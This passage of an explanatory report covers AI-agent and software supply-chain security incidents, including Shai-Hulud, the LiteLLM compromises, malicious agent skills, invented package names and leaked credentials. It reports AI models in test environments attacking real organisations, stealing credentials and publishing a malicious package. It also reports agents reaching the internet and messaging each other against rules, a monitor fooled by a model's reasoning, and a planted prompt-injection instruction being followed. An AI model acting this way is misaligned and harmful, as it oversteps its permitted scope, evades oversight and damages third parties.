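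According to Witts, the vendors have patched all the flaws that Meged found. Projects that use an updated version of the agent should benefit, but OpenAI reorganized only its own pipeline. Underhill reports the researchers' warning that other organizations with similar multi-stage pipelines may still be vulnerable.

Agents sometimes recognize these attacks. In late February 2026, an autonomous bot called HackerBot-Claw probed the pipelines of Microsoft, the software company Datadog and others. The Hacker News reports that when the bot tried to manipulate a code reviewer that ran on Claude, Claude caught the attempt and refused. But in Khan's tests on his copy of Cline's repository, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the planted instruction every time.

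An attacker can also keep trying, because opening another issue takes little effort. If an agent refuses 99% of malicious requests and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A maintainer would probably notice 100 strange issues, though perhaps not before the next nightly release.

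## How do compromised packages and add-ons reach strangers?

Everyone who received Cline's unauthorized release had at least set up a computer to install Cline. A compromised package can also reach people who have never heard of it, because most software relies on other people's packages and downloads them automatically.

### Dependencies and updates

Suppose a dental clinic's website uses the calendar package that the booking site's developer publishes. The calendar uses a package that handles time zones, which uses a small package for reading text files. The calendar is a direct dependency of the clinic's site because the clinic's web designer chose it. The other two are indirect dependencies. The installer downloads them automatically, and the designer may never have seen their names.

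The designer can pin the calendar to one exact version or accept a range, such as any version from 2.0 up to 3.0. With a range, a fresh install usually takes the newest version in that range. Many developers prefer ranges because they get bug fixes automatically, but they get malicious versions the same way. Pipelines often reinstall everything each time they test a change, so a bad release can be running on strangers' servers within minutes.

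The clinic doesn't use an agent, but the calendar's developer does. If that agent exposes the token used to publish the calendar, or malware steals the token from the developer's laptop, a thief can publish a new version under the calendar's name. If 40 projects use the calendar directly and 25 others use each of those, as many as 1,040 projects could install the thief's version. The clinic's staff have done nothing unusual, and the patients whose appointments are on its server don't know that the calendar came from somewhere else.

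### Shai-Hulud

Some people who install a malicious package also publish packages of their own. The Shai-Hulud worm, which first appeared in September 2025, used their credentials to spread. According to NCSC NZ's *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025), an alert from New Zealand's cybersecurity agency, the worm copied the credentials on a machine, logged in to npm as the developer who owned them, and added itself to that developer's packages. Anyone who installed one of those packages could become the next source.

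The worm could still steal every credential on the machine of a victim who published no packages, but it couldn't infect other people through that victim's packages. Developers of popular packages spread it to many more people, though they were no more careless than anyone else who ran an update that day.

The attackers behind the Nx compromise had also stolen credentials in bulk a few weeks earlier, but the security company UpGuard notes that their malware couldn't spread by itself. In early September, a phishing campaign posing as npm tricked developers into giving up access, and attackers put malware in at least two dozen packages. UpGuard dates the worm's first infected package to September 14. Nine days later, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued an alert, *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), that put the total at more than 500 packages.

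The second wave, whose stolen secrets GitGuardian analyzed, began on November 21, 2025, and researchers detected it three days later. BeyondMachines, a site that tracks security incidents, reports that the attackers used more than 350 compromised maintainer accounts and that estimates of infected packages ranged from 492 to 1,000.

A smaller wave, which researchers called Mini Shai-Hulud, followed on May 11, 2026. LiteLLM (2026), a company whose software many AI tools use, reports that the attack involved more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. One of the PyPI packages was for using Mistral AI's models. LiteLLM connects to those models without that package, so the attack didn't affect it.

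These totals are a poor guide to how many people ran the worm, since one package may have a dozen users and another several million. A wave of 170 packages could do more damage than a wave of 500.

In *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*, Krebs (2026) attributes the Shai-Hulud worm to TeamPCP, a group that steals data and extorts its victims. Someone published the source code of the worm's third version in May 2026. Other attackers can now adapt it, so a later infection that looks like Shai-Hulud may not be TeamPCP's work.

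In August 2026, Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, over their alleged roles in TeamPCP. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) reports that the group's attacks compromised more than 1,000 organizations. *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking* (Vicens, 2026) cites a July FBI advisory saying that the group later extorted some of the businesses it attacked.

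### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM's main product, also called LiteLLM, lets a program use models from many companies through a single interface. Developers install it 15 to 20 million times a week, often without knowing, because agent frameworks and other AI tools depend on it.

In March 2026, attackers reached LiteLLM, and then its users, through Trivy, a scanner made by Aqua Security that developers use to look for weaknesses in their software. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) explains that TeamPCP had compromised Trivy and that LiteLLM's pipeline automatically installed the compromised version. LiteLLM at first only suspected this route, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on April 2, confirms that the attack followed the exposure of a token through Trivy.

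On March 24 the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attackers appear to have bypassed the company's release pipeline. The person who published the unauthorized version of Cline had also bypassed that project's pipeline. The malicious LiteLLM versions searched for database passwords, cloud keys and other credentials, and sent them to the attackers.

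Accounts differ on how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when it blocked further downloads. PyPI's figure is probably better, since PyPI runs the registry and imposed the quarantine. The research company FutureSearch counted about 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes (*LiteLLM Hack*), and PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the longer period. The counts are compatible because both work out to roughly 800 to 1,000 downloads a minute.

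PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs took the latest version. The rest were pinned to an older version or limited in some other way, so the compromised release did not affect them.

FutureSearch was the first to report the attack to PyPI. One of its engineers was using the coding tool Cursor with a plugin that depended on LiteLLM, so the bad version was installed as an indirect dependency. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that a bug in the malware made it keep launching copies of itself until the machine crashed. The engineer used Claude Code to help find the cause. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) credits Callum McMahon with the discovery.

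Better-written malware would have left the machine running normally, giving the engineer no obvious reason to investigate. Even with the crash, PyPI didn't receive its first report until 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and it took another 1 hour and 12 minutes to act. Meanwhile, someone using the owner's account closed the public discussion on GitHub, and hundreds of bots filled it with spam, so a worried user would have struggled to find advice there.

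FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended on LiteLLM, and 2,054 of them (88%) accepted the malicious versions. Users of those packages could get a malicious version only if they installed or updated during the attack. People who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy with its components included, were safe because the company had pinned the versions inside it. FutureSearch says the damage to its own systems was minimal and none of its users' data leaked.

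In August, the security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack had affected 2,500 organizations and more than 430,000 pipelines. It named Nvidia, Samsung and Salesforce among those potentially affected. But 430,000 is more than three times the number of downloads PyPI counted, so most of those pipelines can't have downloaded a bad version directly from the registry. CloudSEK says its figures are reconstructed and need independent verification, so they are better read as an estimate of how many organizations and pipelines could have been affected.

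The campaign that hit LiteLLM also reached telnyx, a package for making phone calls from software. Malicious versions appeared on PyPI on March 27 and stayed available for 3 hours and 42 minutes. Datadog Security Labs points out that LiteLLM and telnyx were both real, popular packages, not imitations with similar names. Checking the spelling of a package's name can catch imitations, but it wouldn't have helped anyone in either case.

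### LiteLLM in October 2026

Seven months later, users received another malicious release of the LiteLLM package, version 1.107.0. This time the company's own pipeline built, signed and published it.

The attack traces back to May 27, 2026, when a configuration file in one of LiteLLM's public repositories exposed the master key to its Agent Platform, an experimental system for running coding agents. The company's own account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), says that staff quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation. But nobody revoked the master key, and an attacker used it on October 10, 136 days after the leak.

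The platform's agents used a token to propose code changes on GitHub. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's entire GitHub organization and had no limit on its scope. Although the agents only needed to suggest edits, they could change every repository the company owned, and so could anyone who broke into the platform. Jensen and Wang report no misbehavior by an agent; the agents mattered because someone had stored the token for their use.

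The attacker used the owner's token to obtain the tokens of two engineers and then tried to alter the release process through an ordinary proposal, but strict approval rules blocked it. On October 21, the attacker used the owner's token to switch those rules off and made the pipeline take its code from a malicious repository.

A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that an intruder with the owner's access could have removed the rule anyway, so the change probably only made the attack harder to notice.

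In March, a careful user could have noticed that the new versions had no matching release on GitHub. In October, the package came from the usual pipeline with a valid signature. A signature confirms where a package came from, but not whether the people controlling the pipeline are authorized to do so.

The release appeared on PyPI at 11:39 UTC. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, raised the alarm at 12:06 and PyPI quarantined the version at 13:23. The Docker images, which had been safe in March, contained the malware this time. They stayed available until 14:20 because it was early morning in California and LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them.

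Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. The malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for a program unrelated to LiteLLM. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Some criminals steal cloud accounts to run AI models at the owner's expense.

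So the attacker stole real credentials and tried them. The extent of the damage is much less clear, because no affected organization had publicly confirmed a breach by October 26. Some may not have known about one or may have preferred not to disclose it. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed the version on a computer with internet access to assume that every credential the machine could reach was compromised and to replace them all.

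### Malicious OpenClaw add-ons

OpenClaw users can extend their agents with skills, which are saved instructions like those that spread the screenshot workaround at a software vendor. A skill may also include programs. People share skills on ClawHub, a public marketplace where almost anyone with a GitHub account could publish one in early 2026.

On February 1, 2026, the security company Koi Security reported that 341 of ClawHub's 2,857 skills, or about 12%, were malicious. Its researcher Oren Yomtov had audited every skill on the marketplace with the help of his own OpenClaw agent. Of these 341 skills, all but six appeared to belong to one campaign. They posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers, and their instructions included installing an extra component first. On Macs, that component was a password-stealing program.

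The 12% figure therefore mostly measures one group's effort to flood a new marketplace. It doesn't measure a typical user's chance of installing something malicious, because people don't pick skills at random and the audit didn't count installations.

Koi later raised its count of malicious skills to 824, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills by then, so the share had fallen to about 8%. In the same month, the security company Snyk examined 3,984 skills and confirmed 76 malicious payloads by human review, so at most about 2% of the skills were malicious. It also found critical security problems in 13.4% of the skills, but that category includes careless handling of passwords by honest authors.

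A malicious skill that contains only written instructions, and no program, could still make an agent with email access write to the user's colleagues or friends who have never heard of ClawHub.

There is no good estimate of how often compromised packages and add-ons have hurt people. In the fourth of MITRE's OpenClaw cases, a researcher published a harmless test skill as a demonstration, inflated its download count to make it look popular, and watched developers in several countries run it. OECD's *Security Incidents and Warnings Over OpenClaw AI Agent Vulnerabilities* classes malicious skills as having caused actual theft of personal information, but its summary is AI-generated and doesn't include a number of victims. Koi found working password stealers in a public marketplace, so some thefts are very likely.

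### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes write code that calls for a package that doesn't exist. Usually the installation fails and someone corrects the name. But an attacker who knows which names models tend to invent can register one first, so that installing the package runs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

The original large study is *We Have a Package for You!*, which Joseph Spracklen and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checked whether the packages in them were in the registries. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

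An attacker can't register 200,000 invented names, so it matters how predictably models repeat them. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases, the same name came back every time, and in 39% it never came back. The names that came back every time are the dangerous ones, because an attacker could find them by asking a model the sort of question its users ask.

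The models in that study are well out of date, and current ones probably invent packages less often. *Importing Phantoms*, a 2025 follow-up by Arjun Krishna and colleagues, found that models with better scores on a coding test tended to invent fewer packages, though the rate also depended on the programming language and the request. Coding agents can also check whether a package exists before they install it, but this doesn't help once an attacker has registered the name.

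Package names that models invent can also persist in instructions that people copy. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido reported that one such name, react-codeshift, had spread to 237 repositories. It had first appeared in a set of AI-written skills for agents, which people then copied and adapted. Eriksen registered the name before anyone else could, and he continued to see a few downloads a day, apparently from agents following the instructions. A newer model might never have invented the name, but it could still install the package if a skill's instructions included it.

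In an earlier experiment, Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security registered an invented Python package name and left the package empty. It received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Like Eriksen's, this demonstration harmed nobody. No confirmed harm from invented names is comparable to the theft of credentials through Shai-Hulud or LiteLLM.

An attack of this kind might also be harder to notice. When someone tampers with a package as popular as LiteLLM, thousands of people install it within minutes, and one of them may see something odd. A package under an invented name would be one of the 700 to 800 new projects PyPI receives each day, with few users and no honest maintainer to report a takeover.

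## Why can the assumption fail long before anyone notices?

A personal agent's error can go unnoticed for as long as a malicious software package with few users does, and the delay can determine whether anyone can repair the damage.

Whether a mistake can be undone can depend on how soon someone notices it. Suppose an agent tidying the booking site's database accidentally erases the phone numbers of past customers. The developer keeps nightly backups for 30 days. If the client complains on day 10, the developer can restore the numbers from a backup made before the error. If nobody needs an old customer's number until day 45, every remaining backup was made after the error, and the numbers are lost.

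The failure can go unnoticed for a long time for three main reasons. An event can happen outside the systems that the responsible people watch. A company can change how a tool behaves while the user does nothing. And exposed material can sit in public without doing harm until a stranger finds it.

### Events in places nobody checks

Each person involved with an agent sees a different part of what it does. The user sees the terminal, and an employer's security team sees the company's own accounts. In the PixelLeak cases, the screenshots went to repositories under employees' own usernames, where neither the user nor the security team had much reason to look.

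Secrets also end up in places that companies don't scan. GitGuardian found that about 28% of the secret leaks it tracked occurred only outside code repositories, in chat and other work tools, while only 4% appeared in both. A company that scans only its code would miss that 28%. These figures aren't specific to agents, but an agent that posts progress updates to a chat channel can easily include an error message with a password in it.

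The agent's own report can make the user less likely to look. Suppose the developer asks an agent to check that the booking site sends confirmation emails. The agent sends 300 of them to real addresses from the customer table, sees no errors, and correctly reports that email works. Within minutes, the customers notice confirmations for bookings they never made. But they don't know about the agent, so they write to the client, who may not pass the complaints on until Monday. Meanwhile the developer, who could stop the agent from doing it again, thinks the job is done.

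Those customers at least received something odd, but people whose records outsiders took from Together AI's or Vercel's systems had no visible sign that anything was wrong.

### Grok Build

A user can check an agent carefully and still be wrong about it a week later, because many agents run partly on the maker's servers, where the maker can change them at any time without installing anything on the user's computer. In July 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (also known as SpaceXAI), changed its coding agent, Grok Build, in this way. The change was an improvement, but it showed how much of the tool's behavior users couldn't see or control.

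In *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, the pseudonymous researcher cereblab (2026) examined what version 0.2.93 of the tool sent over the network. Any coding agent that uses a cloud model has to send it some files, but Grok Build also uploaded the whole repository, with its full history, to storage that xAI controlled. To prove this, cereblab planted a file with a unique marker in a project, told the agent not to open any files, and found the marker in the upload. A second, unrelated project gave the same result. In a larger test, on about 12 gigabytes of files that the agent never read, the model received 192 kilobytes, while the storage had received more than 5 gigabytes when cereblab stopped recording.

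When the agent did open a settings file containing fake passwords, the program sent the passwords to the model unaltered and put another copy in the material it prepared for storage.

If the booking site's developer had used this version, the client's database password could have reached xAI as part of the history, even if the developer had deleted it from the current files a year earlier. The client might never have heard of Grok Build. The worst case on record rests on one user's report, quoted in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026). The user said they ran the tool in their home folder and saw it upload their login keys, password manager database, documents and photos.

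Users had little reason to suspect any of this. According to The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud*, xAI had marketed the tool as not transmitting code. The uploads continued even when users switched off "Improve the model", a setting that looked like a way to opt out but governed only training. Even cereblab, a researcher who was looking for uploads, overlooked several gigabytes at first, concluding that the large uploads were failing because an early measurement missed some of the traffic. Someone busy fixing a bug would hardly have noticed them.

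The recordings show that xAI's systems received and stored the data, but not that xAI trained models on it or that any employee read it. Cereblab didn't test whether the program also uploaded files that Git is set to ignore. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex didn't upload the whole repository in the same researcher's comparison, so the practice wasn't standard across coding agents.

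The uploads stopped on July 13. The researcher ran the same version six more times and saw none, because xAI's server had started sending the program a different setting. Another developer found the same setting on their own account. A separate analysis of a later version, 0.2.99, found the upload code still in the program, so xAI could have turned it back on without an update. A user tracking version numbers would have seen no change when the uploads stopped, and none if they had resumed.

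xAI responded in posts on X. It said that it never kept code from customers with zero data retention, and that other users could run a privacy command to turn off retention and delete data they had already sent. When cereblab tested the command, it changed what xAI kept but didn't block what the program sent. Musk promised that all user data uploaded until then would be "completely and utterly deleted." In a later statement, which Willison quotes, the company said it had retained data by default during the early beta and had switched this off for all users from July 12. It also said it had respected users' choice when they disabled uploads. That may be true of some other setting, but turning off "Improve the model" clearly wasn't enough.

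The company also released the program's source code, which outsiders can use to check what the program sends but not what is still on xAI's servers. In its later statement, the company described the retained data as deleted in one sentence and said in another that it was deleting it. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) listed what remained unclear in mid-July: how many users and which versions were involved, how long xAI had stored the data, whether anyone had accessed it, and how customers could verify the deletion. xAI also hadn't explained why it collected whole repositories. Without a start date for the uploads, nobody outside the company can work out how long they went unnoticed.

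The Hacker News advised users not to wait for xAI and to replace any credential that was in a file the agent had read, in a file the project tracked, or anywhere in the history.

Conditions can also change for material kept on a company's own systems. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Only colleagues can see such a secret until someone makes the repository public, as the Nx attackers did with thousands of repositories. The person who saved the secret may have left the company by then.

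### How long leaked credentials keep working

The quiet period between a password's leak and its first misuse can last for years.

In 2022, GitGuardian confirmed that a group of leaked credentials worked. When it retested them in January 2025, nearly 70% still did, and a year later more than 64% did. At that rate of decline, the number of working credentials would take roughly eight years to halve. Owners had already replaced 23% of the valid credentials that leaked in 2025, compared with 36% of those from 2022, which had been public for about three years longer. Owners who replace a leaked credential apparently tend to do it early, and most of the rest seem not to do it at all.

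GitGuardian's explanation is that teams can't replace a secret without risking an outage. Some owners probably also don't know about the leak.

Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them*, published at the end of September 2026, reports a larger count. The company scanned a snapshot of 224 million public repositories assembled for training language models. On July 27 and 28, it tried each credential at the service that had issued it, and 543,699 still worked. Half of these had been public for more than 784 days, and a tenth for more than 6.3 years. The oldest was a key to Amazon's cloud service in a file last changed in 2009.

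The median of 784 days isn't the lifetime of a typical leaked credential, because Truffle Security counted only credentials that still worked and missed any that their owners had quickly cancelled. The snapshot also ended on August 7, 2025, so every credential in it was almost a year old when the company tested it. Both facts push the median up. But Truffle Security dated each leak by the last change to the file, which makes some credentials look newer than they are. The snapshot also leaves out old versions of files, which can hold secrets too.

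Both companies sell tools for finding secrets. They could count only credentials that a program can test, and GitGuardian says 46% of critical secrets can't be tested this way, often because they are ordinary passwords with no recognizable format. So the number of usable credentials in public code is probably higher than either count.

GitGuardian also looked at keys for GitHub Apps, which are programs with their own standing access to repositories. *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 474 leaked keys still worked in September 2026, some with administrator access.

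A working credential can sit in a public file without anyone misusing it, and many of the half million may open nothing of value. But the risk of misuse grows the longer a credential stays active. Suppose a leaked password has a 0.1% chance each day of reaching someone who will use it. The total risk is 0.1% if the owner cancels it after one day, but about 54% if it stays active for 784 days. Until someone uses it, the owner can truthfully say that the leak has caused no trouble.

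By the time someone checks, it may be too late to react. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), a GitGuardian-sponsored article, describes an attacker's AI agent that began taking data with a leaked credential five minutes after it started searching GitHub.

A leaked credential remains dangerous until someone cancels it, even after the leak is detected. Nobody at LiteLLM canceled the exposed master key. GitHub forwards many of the leaked tokens it recognizes to the companies that issued them, but Truffle Security points out that those companies don't have to revoke them. A credential can therefore stay active after both its owner and its issuer have been warned.

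### Anthropic's tests

Organizations with security teams and detailed records have also taken months to notice what their models did. In the cases at Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies were testing how well models could attack computer systems, without some of the safeguards in their released products. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary personal agent would break into anything, but they are relevant because the people running the tests believed, as many personal users do, that the agent couldn't affect anyone outside. Anthropic wrote afterward that a test with only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk."

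Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model has to break into a made-up company's computer and retrieve hidden text. According to the instructions, the setting was a simulation with no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, knew that a misconfiguration had left the machines connected to the internet, and the models attacked real organizations.

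Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious PyPI package, which ran on 15 real systems, and then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into another company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

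The earliest of these incidents dates from April 2026. Anthropic started looking for such cases on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own, and by the next day it had found all three among 141,006 test runs. It contacted the affected organizations on July 27, and the two it could reach hadn't noticed anything.

PyPI's automatic checks had removed the malicious package after only about an hour. But the security company didn't learn from the removal that someone had used its credentials, and Anthropic didn't learn from it that one of its models was on the internet.

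A fourth incident, in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic (2026) found it only in August because its July search had missed a set of transcripts. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Evidence of the January incident had existed for about seven months, but the company had no reason to read it while it believed the tests were sealed off. The runs in the four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so live monitoring would have had time to catch them.

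Anthropic revised its explanation of why the models had attacked real targets. In July it said they believed the targets were part of the simulation. By September it had concluded that they tended to dismiss good evidence that the internet was real. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the setting was real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was allowed.

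A monitor that reads the same reasoning may also be misled by it. Anthropic tested a new monitor that looks for reckless behavior in a model's written reasoning after a run. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated. Someone who judges a personal agent by its explanations could make the same mistake, with less time to check them against what the agent did.

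### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI staff saw warning signs weeks before outsiders were harmed. The company had meant to keep its test agents off the internet and mostly apart from one another. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a later security incident didn't know how significant these observations were.

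On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the message board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, after the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI's security team opened an incident and rebuilt the affected service. The company then restarted the tests, and the agents were back on the internet by July 8.

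The agents were looking for answers to the test, and on July 11 they began running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, through automatic monitoring that uses language models to pick out serious alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, says the detection happened "earlier this week", which would be two to four days after the code first ran. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent system was responsible but did not know whose it was.

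OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, nine days after the code first ran there. Its first public statement said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the alert, but Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI didn't realize its models were responsible until after that announcement.

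The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) reported in a July update that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. At the cloud company Modal, they got in through a page that a customer had left open to anyone. Modal's chief technology officer said the company's own platform wasn't compromised (quoted in Willison, 2026).

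At OpenAI, the delay came more from how people interpreted the alarms than from a lack of them. While everyone assumed that the tests were contained, each sign had a plausible smaller explanation, and fixing the outage seemed to fix the problem. A personal user has far less to watch than a company with hundreds of thousands of test runs, and might spot a strange command on the screen. But most personal users have no overnight monitoring, and they themselves decided that the agent was safe to leave alone.

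### How long discovery took

The lags below run from the start of the harmful activity to its discovery by someone who could respond. A blank cell means the date or length is unknown. The Hugging Face intrusion appears twice because the victim and the company running the agents discovered it at different times. The table can't include harmful activity that no one has discovered yet.

| Event | Began | Discovered | Detection lag | Made public |
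|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious LiteLLM versions on PyPI | March 24, 2026 | March 24, 2026 | 1 hour 19 minutes, to the first report | March 24, 2026 |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face, as discovered by Hugging Face | July 11, 2026 | July 13–15, 2026 | 2 to 4 days | July 16, 2026 |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face, as discovered by OpenAI | July 11, 2026 | July 20, 2026 | 9 days | July 21, 2026 |
| Earliest of the three incidents Anthropic reported in July | April 2026 | July 23–24, 2026 | About 3 months | July 30, 2026 |
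| Anthropic's fourth incident | January 2026 | August 2026 | About 7 months | September 2026 |
| Grok Build's repository uploads | | | | July 12, 2026 |
| Public screenshots at the software vendor in PixelLeak | Early July 2026 | | | September 2026 |
| Theft of Together AI's stored prompts | | | | November 21, 2026 |
| Breach at Vercel | | | | April 2026 |

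## Are agents the cause, or ordinary poor security?

No agent made the mistake behind the malicious LiteLLM versions or the breach at Vercel. In other cases an agent did the damage, but only because someone had left a powerful token in a file or stored the backups with the data. So it's reasonable to ask whether agents cause anything new or just happen to be running when badly secured systems fail.

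### The sceptical case

People leaked keys in huge numbers before coding agents were common. GitGuardian counted about 11 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2021, 14 million in 2022, 18 million in 2023 and 21 million in 2024, all before Claude Code came out in early 2025.

Developers also put other companies' secrets at risk without an agent's help. GitGuardian found that developers associated with 13 consulting firms had leaked 1,834 secrets in incidents it classed as critical or highly sensitive, and that such leaks often come from personal accounts. In October 2025, criminals copied 28,000 repositories from the consulting arm of the software company Red Hat, in a theft that affected about 800 organizations. GitGuardian does not describe an agent playing any part in it. Some official setup guides for AI tools show users how to put a key directly into a settings file, and a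 person who follows such a guide can leak the key as easily as an agent can.

Nearly every deletion also needed a second fault, such as PocketOS's over-broad token. Wang and colleagues provide the best experimental support for this view, since agents in their replications almost never did harm once the hazard was gone. Differences between the replications explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, compared with only 2% for differences between models.

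The 2% shows only that one model behaves much like another. It doesn't show that the surroundings are to blame rather than the agent, because no people took part. If half of the agents ran a test suite that wiped the live database, half of human developers might run it too, or only one in twenty, and the published results would be the same.

People sometimes blame agents for things they didn't do. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but Wang and colleagues found that the broadcaster had investigated and blamed human error.

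### What agents might add

Agents can be very persistent when something blocks a task. A developer who can't attach a screenshot may describe the change instead, but the agents in the PixelLeak cases created public repositories. Wang and colleagues tested this tendency in a simplified version of the Hugging Face incident. They gave tasks to 70 agents on separate machines and kept half from finishing by sending their decryption keys to other agents. A settings file mentioned a shared message board that nobody had told the agents to use. Of the 35 stuck agents, 11 posted requests for their keys, the first after 62 seconds. When the file listed a read-only page instead, none of the 70 posted. In another run, 39 of 50 stuck agents posted despite a rule against messaging other workers.

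People improvise around obstacles too, and agents don't always do so. Wang and colleagues also tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex three times each in a replication of the screenshot leak, and neither agent published anything.

An agent's speed matters mainly before the harmful command. A deletion takes the same few seconds whoever orders it, but a person would first spend minutes finding the token, looking up the right request and typing it. Meanwhile, they might have second thoughts or a colleague might ask what they're doing, but at PocketOS there was almost no time for either.

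Agents can also repeat a bad practice more reliably than people. Developers copy each other's shortcuts, but they also forget them or change jobs. Agents keep using a shortcut once one of them saves it as a skill, as happened with the screenshot workaround at one software vendor.

Finally, agents let people publish software without learning how to secure it. The number of active developers on public GitHub grew by a third in 2025, from 17.1 million to nearly 22.8 million. Leaked secrets for Supabase, a database service popular in AI-assisted projects, rose by 992%. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes engineers who say that companies now give senior engineers' work to junior or less technical staff with AI tools. It also cites a survey in which senior engineers shipped nearly 2.5 times as much AI-generated code as junior ones, so beginners may write only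 a small part of that code.

Agents and poor security can both contribute to the same losses. Suppose that 100 projects have tests that wipe a live database, and that developers who know the projects run those tests by mistake once every five years in each one. That makes 20 wiped databases a year. If agents make the mistake once a year in each project, 100 databases are wiped. The sceptic is right that every loss required a badly set up database, and that fixing the setups would prevent all of them. But agents also made the losses five times as common. There is good evidence that such losses depend on poor setup, but much less evidence for how much more common agents make them.

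### GitGuardian's leak rates

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* comes closest to measuring such a multiple. It found that 1.5% of all public commits in 2025 exposed a credential, compared with 3.2% of those that listed Claude Code as a co-author. The Claude Code commits made up 0.4% of the commits scanned and 0.9% of the leaks. A year earlier, GitGuardian had reported that repositories using AI coding assistants leaked at a 40% higher rate.

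In August 2025, Claude Code commits contained 31 leaked secrets per 1,000, about 2.4 times the human rate. By December, the rate had fallen to 13 per 1,000, about the same as for people.

These monthly figures don't fit the annual 3.2%, which is higher than the worst month's rate. More than a quarter of the year's Claude Code commits came in December, at the low rate, so the average for the year should be no more than about 2.7%. GitGuardian doesn't explain the difference. So "about twice the baseline" is a fair description of part of 2025, but not of the end of the year.

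GitGuardian classed a commit as AI-assisted if an AI tool's own account had made it, or if a line in its message named an AI tool as co-author. It counted all other commits as human. This method can miss a lot of AI use. In a search of more than 180 million repositories, Khosravani and Mockus (2026, *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*) found settings files for Cursor in 28,909 projects but no commits they could attribute to it. GitHub Copilot left traces in fewer than 0.5% of commits.

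GitGuardian's human baseline must therefore include some AI-assisted work, so the measured difference may be too small. If 10% of the baseline commits were AI-assisted and leaked at 3.2%, the true human rate would be about 1.3%, and AI-assisted commits would leak at about 2.4 times that rate. If unmarked AI-assisted commits leak less than marked ones, the correction would be smaller.

Differences in commit length could also exaggerate the agent's effect. For much of 2025, Claude Code commits were about twice as long as human ones. A commit with twice as many lines has more places for a password, so the leak rate per line may have been about the same. GitGuardian reports that the lengths had evened out by the end of the year, as had the leak rates, although elsewhere it describes Claude Code commits as consistently larger. But if agents encourage people to save more work at once, longer commits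 are one of the ways agents cause leaks.

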